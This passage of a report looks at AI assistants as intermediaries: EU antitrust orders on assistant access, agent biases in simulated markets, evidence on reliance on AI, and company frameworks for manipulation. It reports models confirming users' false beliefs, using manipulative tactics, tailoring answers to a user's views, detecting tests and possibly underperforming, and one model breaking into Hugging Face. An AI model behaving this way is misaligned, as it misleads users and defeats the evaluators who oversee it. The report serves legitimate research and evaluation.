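In Europe, Meta is on the other side of the same argument. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia through Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, according to EU competition commissioner Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Meta then changed its policy to allow only its own assistant. In March it let the others back in for a fee, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026). On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while an antitrust investigation continues. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years,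 and that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the load on its systems justified excluding them.

By September Meta was the one seeking access to another company's service, and Constantin reports that it declined Amazon's request to remove the shop from Muse. The same company may defend open access or restrict it, depending on who owns the service.

The Commission's order to Google goes further. The Commission adopted it on 16 July under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. The order covers 11 Android features that Gemini can use and rival assistants mostly can't. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of them. For five features, including control of other apps, Google may require assistants to be certified first. Independent certifiers will do this for free, but Google decides who they can be. Wolters Kluwer's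 *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's earlier draft had taken away.

Google has appealed the order, saying it weakens "vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has also asked the court for interim relief. Apple made a similar complaint when it kept Siri AI out of the EU, saying the rules would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for a complete exemption.

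Both companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but the trade-off is real. The order makes it less likely that one company will be the only intermediary on a phone, but it also means more companies could listen through the microphone and read the owner's messages. Competition protects people from being trapped with a bad assistant, though it does much less for someone who doesn't know the assistant they chose is bad.

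### What agents choose

An agent that gets past these barriers still has to choose well. Imas found that most sales techniques aimed at people fail on AI agents, but agents have weaknesses of their own. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Every model favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they preferred. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose ones the platform endorsed. A platform could therefore lose advertising income and still steer agents, by moving a product to the top row or giving it a badge. Sellers could influence agents too. A product's market share could rise substantially when an AI made small changes to its description to suit AI buyers.

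*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, simulated a market in which some AI agents acted for customers and others for businesses. Every model tested was strongly biased towards the first offer it received, so a quick reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. If a household's agent asked five plumbers for quotes, the job would usually go to the first to reply. Whoever controlled the order in which the quotes arrived could then decide who got the work, without altering the agent or knowing anything about the household.

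Agents can also bargain badly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers, and found that some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Some also got significantly better results for their users than others, which supports Stocker and Lehr's concern that people with better agents will get better terms.

All three experiments took place in simulated markets with models that are now more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the experiments show that an agent acting only on its user's behalf can still be steered by someone who arranges what it sees.

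### One intermediary or many

An AI assistant relies on a language model, runs on a device and has to enter other companies' services. A few companies can control one of these layers while many compete in the others, so whether there will be a single intermediary depends on the layer. Google's share of web search recently fell below 90% for the first time since 2015, according to Lin and colleagues. Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all smartphones.

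Models are easier to replace, partly because some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A small company can build an assistant on such a model without depending on OpenAI or Google for every answer. It still has to get the assistant onto phones and into online shops, and an open model doesn't help when Amazon or WhatsApp refuses it access.

Users can switch assistants today by opening a different app, but they leave behind what the old one had learned about them. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let people take their data elsewhere. That duty applies to services the Commission has designated, and the eight Google services it designated in 2023 include Search and Android but not Gemini. The Commission's second order to Google, on search data, requires it from January 2027 to share anonymised records of what people searched for and clicked on, including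 with AI chatbots that offer search. Those records could improve a rival's knowledge of people in general, but because they are anonymous, they cannot give it a user model of the customer who wants to switch.

Having many providers protects people from a common bias only if the providers' models have different biases. Suppose the 500 households that asked an assistant about their insurance had been split evenly among five assistants. If all five favoured the same plan, it would get 430 of those households, the same as with a single assistant. If three favoured it and two favoured the other plan, it would get 286. Adding the 250 households that chose the plan without asking anyone, its total would be 680 in the first case and 536 in the second.

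The evidence on whether models share leanings is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so using one assistant to check another may catch fewer mistakes than hoped. In the mock shop, however, models differed in which product they chose most often and in how strongly they reacted to price. Giving the same wrong answers to test questions also doesn't show that models would prefer the same insurer. It is therefore plausible that models owned by different companies influence people in the same direction, but the size of this effect in any real market is unknown.

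### What AI does not yet mediate

Many digital systems involve no language model at the point of use. People can tap a card in a shop, make a phone call or open their bank's app without an assistant choosing or rewording anything. Banks often ask for a fingerprint or a code before a large payment. This makes it harder for an AI agent to act alone, although one that can read text messages might see the code. Social media feeds use AI, but mostly recommendation systems, which don't act for the user.

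Sources can also choose not to have their work pass through AI, though not always freely. On 31 August 2026, Google began letting publishers in Türkiye opt out of its AI summaries, about six and a half months after launching them there. The Turkish competition authority doubted that this gave publishers a real choice, because they depend on Google for readers. On 8 October, it ordered Google to set conditions for using their work.

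The condition that there be no easy way round the AI does not yet hold for most tasks. People can still visit the insurer's website, search for a plan by name or telephone someone. Companies keep these alternatives because enough customers still use them. If most customers came through AI agents, an insurer might close its telephone line and stop maintaining its website, much as banks closed branches when their customers moved online. People who had never chosen to go through an AI would then have to.

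## Does reliance on AI turn into dependence?

People can become dependent on an AI even if every insurer still lets them phone instead. They may forget how to compare plans, stop trusting their own judgement or come to need the AI's company. Most research on this measures how much people use AI and how they feel at the time, which is little help in judging whether they could stop.

### Three kinds of dependence

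Practical dependence means a person can't do a task without the AI. Intellectual dependence means they rely on its judgement instead of their own. Emotional dependence means the AI replaces or competes with the people in their life. All three look much like ordinary useful reliance from the outside, and each needs a different test.

| Kind | Useful reliance | Dependence | Evidence that would tell them apart |
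|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | The assistant compares insurance plans faster than its user could | The user can no longer compare them | How well people do the task after losing the AI, compared with people who never had it |
| Intellectual | The user asks for advice and weighs it | The user accepts whatever it recommends, or can't decide without it | Whether people reject bad advice and can reach a decision alone |
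| Emotional | The user talks to the AI and also to friends | The user withdraws from friends, or can't cope when the AI is unavailable | How contact with people and levels of distress change when a trial gives or removes access |

Frequency of use can't replace these tests. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people may chat equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other to manage distress.

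Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, doesn't count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Someone who has forgotten how deductibles work may be just as well off if the assistant is reliable, but they would need that knowledge to find out whether it is.

### Handing over judgement

Many people already ask an AI for advice on important decisions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults online use language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 67% of these users had sought advice on health and lifestyle and 41% on money, but only 11% had used the AI to explore who or what to vote for. The survey does not show how often people follow the AI's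 suggestions.

*Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions released in January 2026, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It treats a conversation as disempowering if the conversation makes a person's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from their own values, or leads them to act against those values.

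Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI distorts their beliefs if it convinces them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It distorts their values if it pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. It distorts their action if they let it write their public comment because they are short of time, and then submit something that doesn't express their view.

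The researchers couldn't determine anyone's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. A doctor has this potential too, because patients depend on the doctor for both treatment and an understanding of their own health, but whether it harms them depends on how the doctor acts.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of distortion. Occasionally asking the AI whether to send a message counted as mild, while leaving many decisions in different areas of life to it counted as severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this test is lenient because it counts a "moderate" rating as a match when the human chose "severe".

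Anthropic reported severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted values in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

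The study also looked for dependence itself. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, users seemed unable to function without the AI, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, roughly a quarter seemed to have no working support from other people, but most had some. Claude usually wasn't pushing users, who asked it what to do and were told.

### What a small rate means

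If people held 100 million chatbot conversations a day and the Claude rate applied, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry severe potential for distorted beliefs. The number of people involved could be lower, because one person may have many such conversations.

The number of people affected depends on how severe cases are spread among users. If they occurred at random in 1 in 1,300 conversations, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 57% chance of at least one severe case in a year. The real share of users affected is probably much lower, because the cases mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional decisions. But those people would then have far more than one each. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show how the cases are spread.

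Transcripts also don't show what people did afterwards. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted in a way they seemed to regret, often by sending a message that Claude had written. One wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures for potential distortion could also be too high, because someone may ask for a script and then not use it.

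Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, but their ratings fell below average once they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Asking for ratings later would therefore reveal some of the regret but few of the false beliefs.

The trend is harder to interpret. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The rate rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started sending ratings. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, which would leave personal conversations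 as a larger share of the sample.

A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, raised a more basic objection. A chatbot that gives someone good advice every day may slowly weaken their habit of deciding for themselves, yet the study would count each of those conversations as harmless. This is a serious gap, because people have the most reason to stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right.

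### Memory, warmth and agreement

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily. In severe cases, it confirmed users' claims that they were victims of a conspiracy or had a divine mission, and many users built on each confirmation.

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and others have proposed that an AI's memory, warmth and agreement influence users' beliefs and can each be adjusted. Agreement can make a doubtful idea seem confirmed. Warmth can make the AI feel like a friend, and memory lets it return to the idea weeks later as part of a shared history. If they are right, a developer could change how firmly users hold a belief by increasing or reducing any of the three.

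This is a hypothesis about causes, and the Claude transcripts can't test it. Agreement and false beliefs appear together in them, but people with firm false beliefs may also be better at getting a chatbot to agree with them. A trial would have to vary memory, warmth and agreement separately and measure beliefs after several weeks. The flattery experiments described earlier varied agreement and measured its effects over a much shorter time. Agreement made people surer they were right in a personal conflict.

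The hypothesis matters for the fear of an AI intermediary because an assistant needs some of the same features to be useful. It has to remember details such as its user's medication, and few people would keep using one that was cold to them. Of the three features, agreement is the easiest to reduce without making the assistant less useful.

### Company and loneliness

The largest recent survey of AI companionship is Gallup's study of people aged 15 to 22, carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gallup surveyed 15,925 people in 16 countries through interviews and online questionnaires between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and 93% had a close friend they saw in person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that young people in most countries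 tended to rate their AI companionship as middling.

Young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people, after Gallup adjusted for other factors, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. For example, if 25% of the others reported high loneliness, about 36% of the companion users would. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else causes both.

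The survey does not support the idea that most young people are replacing their friends with AI, but it can't rule out that a minority are. Its sample is also not fully representative. Gallup used online samples without random selection in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples face to face only in Kenya and South Africa.

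Adults are not much clearer about how chatbots affect them. In Verasight's poll of 504 Americans, *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), 47.5% said chatbots had not changed how connected they felt, 16% felt less connected and 10% felt more. The rest had never used a chatbot. Those who had could only guess how connected they would have felt without one.

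Trials can provide better evidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open).

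Compared with text, both voices led to slightly less loneliness and less emotional dependence, which the researchers measured by asking about distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open ones but less dependent. The random assignment makes these comparisons stronger evidence than anything in the Gallup survey. However, the analysis compared people who had spent the same time with the chatbot, and the voices made people talk for longer, so the comparisons are not fully randomized.

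The trial's most alarming result is a correlation. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more. The whole group became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

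The trial also provides little evidence about heavy users. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent about 28. Most participants had never used a companion app.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) filled one of these gaps in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Random assignment allowed the study to test for a causal effect, but a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect or a large one on a few people.

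*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closer to testing warmth as something a developer can adjust. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with its user more or less strongly. Models that sought one moderately were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health, yet there were signs that they went on wanting it. Such continued wanting without benefit is one of the features that separate dependence from useful reliance.

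### Is it addiction?

Some users describe their own behaviour as addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. People wrote that they couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, that they felt anxious when they tried to quit, and that their work or relationships had suffered. One described chest pain when not chatting.

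These accounts show that some people feel trapped, but not how many, because people who use a chatbot without trouble rarely post about it. Nobody examined the writers, so their distress might have come from a condition they already had.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that people form true attachments to chatbots or develop a behavioural addiction to them. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many studies instead adapt criteria from gaming or internet use. Those criteria can make enthusiasm look like addiction, since a person may think about a useful tool every day and feel annoyed when it fails.

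Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar view of the evidence, rating 16 of 22 empirical studies on dependence and related subjects as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan worked alone and didn't keep full records of the search, so nobody can repeat the review exactly.

The reviews give good reason not to talk about an epidemic of AI addiction, but less reason to dismiss emotional dependence, because people can find an assistant hard to leave without having a clinical disorder. The fear depends only on enough people being willing to put up with a biased or more expensive assistant rather than lose it.

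### What people can do without the AI

The best evidence on practical dependence comes from studies in which people used AI and then lost access to it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In mathematics practice sessions, some classes used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had no AI.

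The ordinary version improved students' practice grades by 48%, and the tutor version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without it. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm to learning depended on the form in which students used it. The tutor's advantage in practice also disappeared in the exam, which suggests that performance with an AI is a poor guide to what a person has learned.

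Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. This doesn't show that asking for explanations caused the better results, because more curious people may both ask more questions and learn more.

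AI help can also teach people a skill. In *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who had used the tool wrote better letters in a later test without it, even though they had put less effort into practising. Seeing a good example seems to have helped them, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily show how to solve the next one.

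The participants in all three experiments were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four centres before and after doctors there began using AI that highlights suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

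The fall could lead to deaths if it reflects a real loss of skill, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain it. The AI was also an image-recognition system, not a language model. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have regained any lost skill after a few weeks without the AI.

The insurance customer is more like the students than the doctors. Most people don't understand basic insurance terms, so they have little skill to lose. An assistant that explained the deductible each year might help its user check the next recommendation, while one that only signed them up for a plan wouldn't improve their understanding.

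### When an assistant changes or disappears

Companies sometimes test users' dependence on an AI product unintentionally, by removing a feature. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users on Reddit responded with grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because people also grieve for a friend who moves away, and customers get angry when a company takes away something they paid for.

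OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Some users had lost a companion and others had lost a way of working, but the complaints alone don't show how many were in each group.

A few reactions have been far more serious. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 documented cases, including a 35-year-old man who was strongly attached to a chatbot. When the service changed, he experienced delusional grief and became aggressive towards his family and the police. Suddenly withdrawing an AI may therefore be dangerous for someone who is already unwell, though a single case can't show how common this is.

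People who try to quit chatbots by themselves have mixed success. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, an account of the research on Reddit posts, reports that deleting the app helped some users but not others, and that willpower was often not enough. The users described their own experiences and weren't assigned a method, so their posts can't establish which method works best.

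Developers have tried several measures, usually after something went wrong. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that Character.AI added suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit and that OpenAI reduced flattery after reports of psychosis. They tested four models on 2,160 simulated crises based on the 18 cases, and an AI judge rated 37% of the replies as likely to make things worse. Developers can use the simulation to find replies that need fixing before a product is released, but it can't show that fixing them makes real people less dependent.

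Monitoring has the same limit. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight kinds of behaviour, including an AI telling users that it needs them to return and presenting itself as better than human relationships. Averaged across the eight behaviours, the best detector was right in 86% of the cases it flagged and found 76% of the cases a human had marked. The researchers measured the AI's behaviour because a transcript doesn't reveal whether the user came to harm, and they left the choice of remedy to future work.

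Anthropic suggests looking for patterns across a user's conversations and teaching people to notice when they hand over their judgement. Both are plausible, though the first requires a company to keep an even closer watch on the people it wants to protect. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (2025) reports a call for evidence-based treatments for problematic dependence.

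The strongest safeguard tested so far is the mathematics tutor that gave hints, but it protected a skill rather than judgement or friendships. To study judgement and friendships, researchers could randomly assign some regular users to spend a month without their assistant, with medical support for anyone at risk. They could then check whether people made decisions alone, saw more of their friends and did their usual tasks as well as before. Checking again several months later would show whether any early distress or loss of skill had passed.

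## How laboratories, governments and researchers have assessed the risk

Some AI companies test how a new model affects people, but the tests last minutes rather than months. In their safety frameworks, companies say what they test for and what they will do if they find a dangerous ability. The frameworks deal mainly with weapons, hacking and AI that escapes human control, and companies disagree about whether to include manipulation.

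### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company graded each from "low" to "critical". In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

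OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed, but the fear of an AI intermediary does not fit the criteria well. An assistant that shifts its users' choices a little each month causes no instantaneous harm, though the harm might still be irremediable if most people got their news through the same assistant by the time anyone noticed. Measurement is even more difficult, because researchers can measure the effect of a nine-minute conversation but not yet that of several years of small influences.

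In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category. The company created these categories for abilities, such as deliberately underperforming, that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria. This is a good objection, because a risk that nobody can measure well is an obvious subject for research. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

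OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates covert influence operations, and has written rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Only the Model Spec governs how ChatGPT treats ordinary users, since the other measures are aimed at people who misuse it.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules a year later because of new laws. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives election interference as one example.

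The other three risks have tiers. For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest tier may help no more than public sources do, while one in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

That is sensible for propaganda, because a single political post reveals little about who asked for it, while hundreds of accounts posting the same message are easier to spot. But if every copy of an assistant slightly favoured one insurer, there would be no suspicious account to find. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also focuses on sudden disasters, giving the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An assistant that led two million households to overpay by $500 each would cost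 them $1 billion, but few people would call that an incident.

OpenAI announced in August that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, one unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level, but the document still linked to the 2025 framework. Hacking prompted the revision, so there is no particular reason to expect it to restore persuasion to the framework.

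### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The framework was then 16 months old, according to Google DeepMind's list of versions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that changes opinions but not behaviour would not meet the threshold, and one that slightly skews an insurance market probably would not either.

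If a model reached the threshold, Google would release it only after an internal body accepted a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. The company also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups other than states. It doesn't recommend stronger protection, partly because this kind of harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. Society's ability to defend itself is a weaker reason when the model is an intermediary, because it could filter out the warnings that such a defence relies on.

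Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" using a released or stolen model. The threshold therefore doesn't cover a company that uses its own assistant to steer its customers, which is the main concern of Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar. In another part of the framework, Google addresses AI that has its own aims by assessing whether the model could evade oversight.

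Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the threshold. The company recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform. It had 421 of them talk to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

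Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came close to the level at which Google would investigate further. In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its instructions were simply to help the user reach a decision.

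This is a serious test that used real people and measured some of their behavior. Signing a petition is a small step, though, and the chatbot had no history with any participant. The result supports Google's conclusion about a chatbot in one session, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that has read someone's mail for three years.

In Google's larger study of the same model, how much the model influenced people on one topic did not predict how much it influenced them on another. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) wrote that the company would next look at audio, video, images and "agentic capabilities", meaning the ability to carry out tasks. Including agentic capabilities would bring the tests closer to the fear described in this report.

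Google has since released a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does worse in them. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model recognises tests much more often than earlier ones did, and it is unclear how much this affects the results. For manipulation, this would matter most in automated tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model might treat a simulated customer honestly only after working out that the customer was not real.

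### xAI, Anthropic and Meta

xAI, the company that makes Grok, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but tests for it with a word game. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes MakeMeSay, a test OpenAI devised. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first. It loses if the other model guesses the word or gets through 15 turns without saying it. Grok 4.20 played against a version of Grok 3 Mini and won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the new model's powers of persuasion posed no significant risk.

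The game is poor evidence for that conclusion. The British political trial found that models persuade mainly by giving people many facts, which would not help much in a game where the aim is to make an opponent say a word such as "umbrella". The more advanced Grok also did worse than the older one, so the game may measure something other than general skill in influence.

In a more relevant test from the same document, xAI took questions from real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and had simulated users ask them while expressing opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers in 35% of the pairs, about the same share as Grok 4. An assistant that tells believers and sceptics different things is adapting to its user in a way that could mislead both. xAI lists this result under loss of control rather than manipulation.

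Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold for them, because the company had decided it did not understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. These documents may not reflect either company's current rules, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. Anthropic has also studied the problem separately from its policy, in the research on Claude conversations and the experiment with fifty analysts.

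### Public assessments and European law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both parts of the fear, but in separate sections. In the section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments, AI-written material can be about as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and that its use for manipulation in the real world is documented but not yet widespread. In the section on human autonomy, they discuss weaker critical thinking, people's tendency to accept AI output without checking it, and companion apps. This division reflects the existing research, since researchers rarely study a system that both influences people and handles their affairs.

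The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has contributed some of the best evidence on how AI influences people. Its researchers helped run the British political trial and the month-long trial of models that sought a relationship with their users. These are studies of what AI can do to people in general, and companies do not have to pass them before releasing a product.

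European Union law addresses part of this fear. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators don't have to prove that a company or an AI intended to distort behaviour, only that the techniques had that effect. Another ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

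Suppose the insurance customer lived in Europe and had a chronic illness. An assistant that played on his anxiety about the rent to hide a large deductible might violate the ban, if a court considered losing $2,280 a year significant harm. The ban would probably not apply to the assistant that sent 680 of 1,000 households to one insurer, because no household was worse off.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to the fear than OpenAI's definition does. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. The code's description of it includes personalised targeting and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, exerted over several exchanges, neither of which OpenAI's definition mentions. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in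 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers against manipulation, the Commission will need a convincing way to measure it. Companies currently take different approaches: one recruits 610 people, another uses a word game, and a third prefers to wait and monitor.

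### Tests with simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically try to persuade someone to join a terrorist group. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to simulate the user.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 situations in which someone asks an AI for help with emotional support, decisions close to the limits of what rules allow, public controversies, shopping, or life plans. GPT-4o plays the user, working from a written description of the user's personality and weaknesses. The model under test plays the assistant and receives an instruction that the user can't see. After four turns, GPT-4o also acts as judge and scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as inventing facts, creating false urgency and encouraging dependence. The judge reads the assistant's private reasoning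 as well as its replies.

Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Because most of the more capable models scored high, Yue and colleagues suggest that ability may increase the risk. GPT-5.4 was capable but scored low, which suggests that a developer can train a capable model to manipulate less. Shopping advice was among the subjects with the most manipulation. No model flatly denied a fact, and the most common strategies were subtler, including flattery.

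Yue and colleagues also rated the simulated user's resistance from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). Resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a strong correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o played the user, so this result shows only how that model behaves when it plays a person. The benchmark is better for comparing assistants' behaviour than for predicting how real customers would react.

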